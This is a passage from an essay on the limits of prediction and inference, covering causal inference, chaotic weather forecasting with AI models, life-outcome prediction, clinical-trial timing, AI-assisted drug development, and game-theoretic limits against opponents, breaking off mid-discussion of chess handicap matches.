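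Suppose records show that 40% of a population take a vitamin and are healthy, 10% take it and are ill, 10% don't take it and are healthy, and 40% don't take it and are ill. One explanation is that people decide at random whether to take the vitamin, and that it raises their chance of being healthy from 20% to 80%. Another is that the vitamin does nothing, but 80% of healthy people take it and only 20% of ill people do. Both explanations predict exactly these percentages, so a billion more records would not favour either one.

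An experiment with about a hundred volunteers would probably show which explanation is right. If researchers toss a coin to decide who takes the vitamin, 80% of the takers should be healthy under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of question: what we see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had done something else. For almost every system of causes, in a precise mathematical sense, complete answers to one kind of question are not enough to answer every question of the next kind.

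Even experiments don't settle everything. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the recovery of the other half, who would have recovered on their own. Researchers can't tell which is true from the trial, because they can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same time.

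The theorem still allows observation to reveal causes in some cases. If a lottery had decided who got the vitamin, the records would be enough to show its effect, but the knowledge that there was a lottery would have to come from outside them. The limit is fixed for a mind that has only the records. For one that can run a trial, it is a resource limit, and the resources needed include the time the trial takes.

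### Three frames of a falling apple

People disagree about how much a superior mind could infer from very little data. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending about four million bits in six weeks. The bits form a grid, and two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third grid, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional universe. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

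Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but this limit can be very high. Picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, and a single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains over seven million bits.

But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity, which is the main point of a reply by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. Three frames might show that the apple accelerates downwards, but not why. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. Two apples that fall side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart,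 gravity would move each of them about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and a light breeze would push them much harder.

Evidence for general relativity is harder still to find. Astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was drifting from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, an effect that a webcam pointed at an apple would not detect. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A world without general relativity can therefore produce convincing frames of apples, so the frames alone can't establish the theory.

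Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, and titotal's objections to that claim are very strong. If Yudkowsky meant only that the theory would be somewhere on a long list, he may well be right, but seeing the apple would contribute little, since mathematicians invent geometries without such observations.

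*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds that even if three frames did contain enough information, a mind that started with no knowledge would need many steps to build up its concepts one after another. The post doesn't estimate how many. One reader replied that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, had started with only the rules of chess and rediscovered centuries of strategy by playing against itself, which didn't look slow. That is a good reply about speed, but it doesn't carry over to physics. The rules of chess fully determine which move is best, so AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, whereas nobody can give an AI the complete rules of nature to practise on.

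Better ideas might still get more out of existing measurements. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) notes that great advances in physics often began when data were scarce or misunderstood, and that new mathematical structures then guided physicists. Its list of AI discoveries includes new predictions and equations, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks in physics. A real AI would also start with the contents of libraries rather than three frames, as titotal acknowledges.

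### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Forecasts can fail even when the forecaster knows the laws perfectly. Because small errors grow in a chaotic system, a forecast eventually becomes no better than the long-run average. The time this takes is the predictability horizon. If errors double every *τ* days, a starting error *e* reaches the largest useful error *E* after

*T* = *τ* log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements that are ten times better add 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6. Four extra weeks would take measurements about 16,000 times better, which might be hopelessly expensive, but the formula sets no maximum. This is a resource limit.

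In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a system in which each improvement in measurement adds less to how far ahead we can predict. Weather has features of many sizes, from gusts to pressure systems as wide as a continent, and the small ones change fastest. An error about a gust soon becomes an error about a cloud, then about a storm. Finer measurements delay this, but by less each time, because errors grow faster at smaller scales.

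For illustration, suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the largest size to the largest ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts the time for the next step to about 0.63 of what it was. The total is then

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

| Number of halvings | Days gained if errors double every two days (halving the error) | Days gained with many scales (halving the smallest feature measured) |
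|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 13.5 |

In the right-hand column, neither better instruments nor more money can extend the prediction horizon past 13.5 days. Researchers can tell the two kinds of limit apart by repeatedly improving the measurements and checking whether each improvement extends the horizon by as much as the last.

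Researchers can study how small errors grow by running two simulated forecasts from almost identical starting points, which nobody can do with the real atmosphere. In models built on the equations of physics, the smallest differences grow fastest, and each further reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by less, as Lorenz expected. The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is therefore conditional on the real atmosphere passing errors from small scales to larger ones as these models do, which nobody has proved.

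The length of the weather forecasting horizon is also uncertain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes. More recent simulations put the horizon at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

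### Have AI models broken the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to test whether any starting state would keep its forecasts close to the real weather for longer than two weeks. For 732 start times in 2020, they began with a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, ran the forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made them, and repeated the process hundreds of times over increasingly long periods, up to 14 days. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued to 32 days.

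The adjustments to the starting states were no larger than the typical errors in reconstructions of those states. They cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the longer runs, forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist. They argue that the atmosphere must therefore be predictable for at least a month at large scales, and that errors about gusts and clouds may have little effect on continental weather.

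The main objection is that AI weather models lack the fast growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model from almost identical starting points and found that the differences grew only slowly. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested more models and report that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit, and the others showed one only because of numerical noise. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly, though the tests covered only one starting date.

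Vonich and Hakim compared GraphCast's forecasts with the real weather, not with another run of GraphCast, so a flaw in the model should have made its forecasts worse. But their adjustments to the starting states might have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

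A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), made this explanation more plausible. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if those changes also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79%. They write that their results make their earlier interpretation less certain, because they can't tell where real predictability ends and overfitting begins.

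*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the error growth is missing because AI weather models learn from coarse data that leave out small, fast features. The models would then learn the average effect of those features without the errors they produce. To test this, the researchers trained 12 networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. A network given the full data showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

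Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grow at a constant rate. In the version that steps one hour at a time, errors grow much faster and forecasts are useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy the traces of past weather. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past.

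An AI model can thus forecast well and still be poor evidence of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. If errors in a model always grow at a constant rate, the horizon will look like a resource limit, however errors grow in the real atmosphere. The claim that no AI will ever forecast the weather on a particular day three weeks ahead is plausible but unproved, and nobody has yet shown how to make such a forecast without already knowing the answer. Forecasts can still improve, because errors in today's measurements are large enough to spoil most of them before the butterfly effect matters.

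### Predicting how a child's life will turn out

Human lives are hard to predict even when nobody is trying to defeat the prediction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered each child's life from birth to age nine, and the researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or had job training.

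Teams saw the real outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their final predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret. The score was

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of guessing the average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. Of 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, the best scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11% smaller than guessing the average would. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

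All of this is a record of failure rather than an impossibility proof, though 160 teams working on the same data make it a good one. To find out what had gone wrong, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They organised what they found around a standard formula. If *X* is the recorded data, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the prediction, the average squared error is

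E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*(*X*))²].

The first term on the right is the variation among families whose recorded data are identical. It comes from things the survey didn't ask about or measured badly, and from events that happened after the last interview. No intelligence can reduce it without more data about each family. The second term is the gap between the prediction and the best possible prediction from the same data. It is large when there are too few families to learn from, and better methods can shrink it.

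Newer AI models could therefore improve on the 2020 scores only by reducing the second term, and nobody knows how large that term is. To measure the first term directly, researchers would need many families with the same 12,942 answers, but no two families are that alike. The low scores are consistent with a maximum just above what the teams achieved, or with a much higher one that models could reach only with data from far more families.

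Most of this is a resource limit, since researchers could ask better questions of more people. But a survey that ends when a child is nine can't record a parent's illness three years later. A survey at age 14 could, but predicting from age 14 is an easier task than predicting from age nine. A city that wants to prevent evictions might gain more from last month's rent records than from a better algorithm.

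## How long experiments and tests must run

A drug trial that measures heart attacks has to wait for them to happen. The time an experiment takes has four parts, and each can be shortened in different ways.

| Part of the duration | Example | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The process under study | A human cell takes about a day to divide | A faster stand-in, or an earlier sign of the result |
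| The wait for enough events | A heart trial may need hundreds of heart attacks | More participants, participants at higher risk, or a larger effect |
| Steps that must follow one another | Chemists test one molecule before they design the next | Fewer and better-chosen steps |
| Set-up | Hospitals sign contracts and recruit patients | Money, planning and staff, including AI |

In March 2020 the RECOVERY trial began testing treatments for COVID-19 in British hospitals, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduces deaths among patients who need oxygen. The trial was this fast because thousands of patients were arriving, the researchers followed each one for only 28 days, the organisers kept the paperwork simple, and the drug had been used for decades and so needed no early safety studies. Nobody could test a drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease that quickly, because the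 disease takes many years to develop.

### How many deaths a drug trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug helps heart patients live longer. They give it to a randomly chosen half of the patients and a placebo to the rest. The hazard ratio (HR) is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, so an HR of 0.8 means the drug cuts the death rate by 20%.

The precision of the answer depends on the number of deaths. A trial of 10,000 people in which nobody dies reveals nothing about the hazard ratio. If *D* patients die in all, split roughly evenly between the two groups, the estimate of ln HR has a typical error of about 2/√*D*. The true value has to be large compared with this error, which leads to

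*D* = 4(*z*α/2 + *z*β)²/(ln HR)².

The two *z* values set the trial's error rates. If the first is 1.96, a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to make a difference. If the second is 0.84, a drug that works as well as expected has an 80% chance of passing. The last column below assumes a death rate of 10% a year without the drug. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patient-years needed |
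|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,829 | 29,800 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 7,000 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 880 |

A more effective drug can be tested in a shorter trial. To detect the benefit of a drug that halves the death rate, researchers need to observe about a tenth as many deaths as they would for one that cuts the rate by a fifth. But when better routine care halves the death rate, testing the next drug takes twice as many patient-years, which can make the trial longer.

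Researchers can get 7,000 patient-years by following 7,000 people for one year or 3,500 for two, so the wait for events is mostly a resource limit. But the formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout. A one-year trial will miss a benefit or liver damage that begins only after three years, however many people take part.

Researchers choose the standard of proof. If they accepted a 20% risk of a false positive from a useless drug and a 50% risk of missing a good one, they would need 132 deaths instead of 631 to test for a hazard ratio of 0.8, but they would make many more mistakes.

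### The no-failure rule

Rare failures take even longer to rule out. If a type of car is involved in deaths at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance that it covers *m* miles without one is e^(−*λm*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *λ*, a tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

*m* = −ln 0.05/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If one person died during the test, it would need about 435 million miles. Showing that the car is 20% safer would take more than ten billion miles.

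A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Ten thousand cars would need 46 days. Adding cars shortens the test but doesn't reduce the miles required, and the results apply only to the software version that drove those miles. A company that changes its software every month has to start again each time or find another reason to think the new version is as safe as the old one.

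This limit is fixed for anyone whose only evidence is a count of deaths. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a car that rarely hurts anyone in city traffic might still kill people in unusual crashes at high speed.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A good one saves years of waiting. Drugs for HIV reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and patients whose virus stays low live much longer, so researchers can judge a new drug by its effect on virus levels before they have data on survival.

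Other surrogates have led doctors to use harmful treatments. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

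A more recent disappointment is pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People born with high levels have more heart attacks, but Novartis announced in September that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a large trial (Beasley 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Reuters).

A surrogate can rise and fall with the outcome and still mislead. It is reliable only if almost all of the drug's effect on the outcome runs through the surrogate. Researchers check this by comparing trials of similar drugs that measured both, to see whether the drugs that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. This check requires several earlier trials that ran long enough to measure the real outcome. Even then, a new kind of drug may affect the outcome by a path that none of the earlier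 drugs used.

### Using heat to speed up ageing

Engineers who want to know whether a component will last ten years can heat it. Many chemical reactions follow the Arrhenius relation, in which raising the temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂, measured from absolute zero, multiplies the speed by

exp[(*E*a/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)].

*E*a, the activation energy, is the energy molecules need to react, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *E*a is 0.7 electronvolts, a part at 85 °C ages 96 times as fast as one at 25 °C, so 38 days in an oven can replace ten years on a shelf.

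The answer depends heavily on *E*a. If it is really 0.5 electronvolts, the part ages only 26 times as fast, and the same 38 days represent less than three years. Engineers can estimate *E*a by running tests at several temperatures, but they have the least data at ordinary temperatures, where parts fail slowly.

Heat can also set off a different process. A hen's egg hatches after three weeks at about 38 °C but cooks at 85 °C. Some causes of failure, such as wear, may barely respond to heat. In the 1980s General Electric ran hundreds of new refrigerator compressors under harsh conditions for two months, which its engineers took to represent five years of use. None failed, but the company later had to replace about a million of the compressors in customers' homes.

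### Parallel and adaptive trials

Researchers can save time by spending more to run tests side by side. Twenty drugs tested at once take no longer than one, and if they share a placebo group, researchers need 21 groups of patients instead of 40. But testing more drugs makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If all 20 are useless and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%, so researchers need a stricter standard or a second trial of the drugs that pass. Companies can also save time by starting one step before the previous one has finished, as makers of COVID-19 vaccines did, but they lose the money they spent on that step if the product fails.

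In an adaptive trial, researchers change course as results arrive, under rules they set beforehand. The simplest kind stops early when the answer is clear. With the number of tosses fixed in advance, it took about 54,000 to tell whether the coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time with a 1% risk of error. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cuts the average to about 22,500 tosses, though an unlucky run can take longer.

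Researchers who check their results five times, and stop as soon as a test at the usual 5% level finds a significant difference, raise their risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early also leaves less data on late side effects and tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials often stop when chance has made the results look better. Adaptive designs help least when outcomes are slow. If each result takes five years, the researchers may have enrolled every patient before they learn anything that could change the plan.

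### Simulated patients

Human trials usually start with a small Phase 1 study of safety. A medium-sized Phase 2 and a large Phase 3 then test whether the drug works. Beasley reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, and that several companies now simulate trials to predict failures. One of them, BioinvestGPT in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to simulate people who meet a trial's entry rules, then tests a model of the drug on them. Some simulations take a month or less.

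In July 2026 BioinvestGPT sent Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. By October it had been right about five of six. It correctly forecast that a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine would succeed, that a muscular dystrophy drug and a heart drug would fail, and that another heart drug, Wainua, would show a weak benefit. It wrongly forecast that pelacarsen would work. It also forecast that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two Phase 3 trials against the most common type of lupus. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reported on December 3 that the drug had missed its main goal in both trials but succeeded against a form of lupus that affects the skin.

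Six out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because drugs often fail. Someone who forecast disappointment every time would have been right about five of the seven, counting Wainua's weak benefit as a disappointment. Before the litifilimab results, Diana Gallagher of Biogen said that an algorithm that relies on past trials may be prone to predicting failure in lupus, because only two biologic drugs have won approval for the disease. The sample is also so small that a method that is right only 48% of the time would get at least six out of seven about once in 20 attempts.

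Another company, QuantHealth, claims to predict Phase 2 results with 88% accuracy. Nationally, an average of 28.9% of Phase 2 trials succeed, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 71% of the time, and the claimed improvement is 17 percentage points. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade magazine, compares the 88% with the 28.9% success rate instead, which makes the improvement look like 59 points.

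An imperfect simulator could still be very useful. Out of 100 drugs ready for Phase 2, about 29 would succeed. If a simulator correctly judged 88% of the good drugs and 88% of the bad ones, it would select about 34, of which about 25 would succeed. Companies would run about a third as many trials and lose three or four good drugs, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

A simulator contains only the biology its makers know or their data capture, so someone has to check it against real trials. After the pelacarsen trial, BioinvestGPT found that its model had left out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. The no-failure rule gives an idea of how many checks are needed. It takes 29 correct forecasts in a row to show with 95% confidence that a simulator is right at least 90% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. It takes 299 to show, with the same confidence,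 that it is right at least 99% of the time.

Old trials can supply some of these checks quickly if the simulator was not trained on their results and the new drug works in a similar way. Otherwise the checks require new trials, and if the outcome takes ten years to appear, so does the first real check. After that, a good simulator could save time on many later drugs. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a scientific review that also calls for validating AI tools for trials before trusting the promised savings.

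### What AI has changed in drug development

So far AI has saved the most time before human trials begin. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report from November, gives figures from several large companies. Novartis now takes 18 months to two years to go from starting a project to a drug candidate, down from three years. Novo Nordisk has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules from about eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four, so the work takes 12 weeks instead of about 64. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug because AI let it skip a study to choose the dose.

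Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) describes a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. The survey found that AI cuts the time and cost of work before clinical trials by as much as 70%. These figures are the industry's own estimates.

Within trials, AI has mostly reduced set-up time. *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that 13 drug companies said AI saves weeks in finding hospitals and participants and in drafting documents. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh said that the biggest costs are in running Phase 2 and 3 trials. He doubted that AI would soon help much with enrolling patients and monitoring data at hundreds or thousands of sites.

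The evidence on success rates for AI-discovered drugs is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% passed Phase 1, well above the industry average. About 40% passed Phase 2, which was not clearly better than average given the small sample. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also reports an advantage in Phase 1, but one that might not last. Primack and Rychlewski describe a more recent paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that its drugs have the usual difficulties in Phase 2.

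This pattern makes sense because Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule's safety in people, which better chemistry can improve. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong.

The most advanced drug with a large contribution from AI is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Beasley that researchers had found the target through human genetics and used machine learning to "polish" the molecule. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that American regulators should decide on the drug by mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for a rival pill. BioinvestGPT forecasts that zasocitinib will fail in Phase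 2 trials against two bowel diseases, whose results are due before the end of the year.

AI played a larger part in rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, because it helped find the target as well as design the molecule. In a trial with 71 participants, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Sixteen participants stopped treatment before week 12, seven of them because of liver problems, and the researchers called for larger and longer trials. Lung capacity is also a surrogate for what patients mainly want, which is to live longer and breathe more easily.

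Results for other drugs vary. Recursion's REC-4881 reduced polyps by 43 to 53% in people with an inherited bowel disease, but IntuitionLabs notes that the company dropped another drug, REC-994, after an encouraging Phase 2 result. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of AlphaFold, had not given a drug to any patient by mid-2026.

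In March researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most are at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow who worked on the count, told Reuters that the number should rise sharply but that these drugs probably won't win approval any faster. Fiona Marshall of Novartis thinks AI could eventually take five years off the discovery work before trials, but could not bypass safety trials in people (Fortune, 2026).

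### Do experiments limit even a superintelligence?

Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that the need for experiments would limit even a superintelligence. He accepts that it would think of better hypotheses, but it would still have to find out which were true, and experiments in the physical world take time however clever the experimenter is.

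Luuk tested the argument with simulated researchers who choose one hypothesis at a time from a long list. Some hypotheses become testable only after others have succeeded. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1, the chance that a researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction *r* of the list is productive, the chance of a productive choice is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

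Suppose 1% of the list is productive. An ordinary researcher with *β* = 0.1 makes a productive choice 10.9% of the time, and a superintelligent one with *β* = 0.9 does so 90.1% of the time, about eight times as often. As *r* approaches zero, this advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the two values of *β*. In the simulations it reached 8.9.

Even a perfect chooser of tests needed to run about nine, one after another. It finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. Luuk also found that a large advantage need not mean fast progress. In an easy search, superintelligence was only 1.8 times as fast as ordinary intelligence. Adding useless hypotheses raised this to 7.5 times, but mostly because the ordinary researcher slowed down, while the superintelligent one went from 12 steps to 13.

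These results illustrate the argument more than they support it. The minimum time follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence never makes a test faster. The ninefold maximum follows from the chosen values of *β*, and the advantage reached 82-fold when Luuk compared the superintelligent researcher with an almost random one. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

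A better experimenter can also check many hypotheses with one test, which the model does not allow. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes two months. Testing them one at a time would take about 85 years on average. A tester who mixes half the compounds together can find out which half contains the right one. Repeating this on the half that contains it identifies the compound after ten tests, or 20 months.

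An even faster method is to give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures at once, one for each digit. Each mixture contains the compounds whose numbers have a 1 in that position. After two months, the mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. The method fails if the compounds interfere with one another or become too dilute to work. If it succeeds, the only remaining wait is the two months for a single test, which only a faster kind of test could shorten. Novo Nordisk's figures include savings from both fewer rounds and shorter ones.

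Some people think a superintelligence could skip many experiments. Luuk cites Nick Bostrom's argument that it could infer a great deal from little evidence, but replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. That 48-year gap is weak evidence that confirmation had to take so long, because physicists spent much of it developing and building accelerators powerful enough to find the particle. A mind confident enough in a theory could also act on it before anyone had confirmed it, at the risk of being wrong.

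Luuk accepts that the argument is weak for purely digital tasks. A program that searches for flaws in other software can run thousands of tests a second, so slow experiments offer little protection against a fast attacker.

The argument is strongest for facts that take decades to appear, such as whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75. Researchers can skip part of that wait by looking for early signs of the disease in blood samples that hospitals froze decades ago. Those samples might suggest a good surrogate, but the people who gave them never took the new drug, so the samples can't confirm that it prevents dementia.

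## Limits set by opponents

Unlike nature, an opponent will try to ruin a plan. In some contests a weak player can hold a far more intelligent one to a draw, and in a few the weak player can guarantee a win.

### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails in secret and then show their pennies. One wins a penny if the sides match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. A player who follows a pattern will lose to anyone who spots it. A player who tosses the penny instead of choosing will break even on average, whatever the opponent does. Even a superintelligence that had studied this player for years would guess right only half the time, because the toss doesn't depend on the player's habits.

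The game value is the result each side can guarantee however well the other plays. In matching pennies it is zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a value exists in every two-player game where the choices are finite and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the two players make their choices, and *u*(*p*, *q*) the first player's average winnings. Then

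max over *p* of [min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*)].

On the left side of the equation, the first player sets probabilities and the second finds the best reply. On the right, the second player goes first. Since the two sides are equal, a player with the right probabilities loses nothing if the opponent knows them, as long as each actual choice stays secret.

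The value of a game can favour one side. Suppose the matcher wins three pennies for two heads and one penny for two tails, and loses two pennies whenever the coins differ. The other player can profit on average from this seemingly fair game by showing heads at random three-eighths of the time. The matcher then averages 3 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8 = −1/8 of a penny by showing heads, and 1 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8 = −1/8 by showing tails. Over a thousand rounds, any matcher, however intelligent, can expect to lose about 125 pennies.

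These limits are fixed, but they protect only people who randomise, and most people are bad at it. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. Its opponents could have held it to 50% by tossing a coin, but they would also have given up any chance of exploiting the machine's habits, because a player who tosses a coin only breaks even, even against someone who shows heads every time.

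### Solved games

In games with no chance and no hidden information, the best strategy needs no randomness, and the result of best play by both sides is fixed as a win, a loss or a draw. In 2007, after computations that ran on and off for 18 years, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw, so no intelligence can beat a player who follows their solution. They didn't have to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because a proof that one side can always draw must cover every move the opponent might make but needs only one good answer to each. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa used a similar approach to show that Othello, with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw, so the same limit applies there.

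Few people could memorise such a solution, but a very good player may not need to. Marion Tinsley, a mathematician who lost only a handful of games of checkers in four decades, beat Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. He made so few mistakes that a better opponent would have had little to exploit, just as a careful child can draw against anyone at tic-tac-toe.

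Chess leaves more room for mistakes. Nobody has solved it, and most experts expect that it is a draw too, but that does not help the best human players. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives ratings from 2023 of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, then the highest-rated human. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen would score

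1/(1 + 10^(706/400)) ≈ 0.017

points a game, or the equivalent of one draw in about 30 games. That is only a rough guide, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

### How large a handicap skill can overcome

Chess also lets us measure how much superior skill is worth, by having the stronger player start without one of their pieces, which is called giving odds. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. With perfect play, a player who starts a knight ahead should almost certainly win.

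Developers have trained versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero to play at a disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess.

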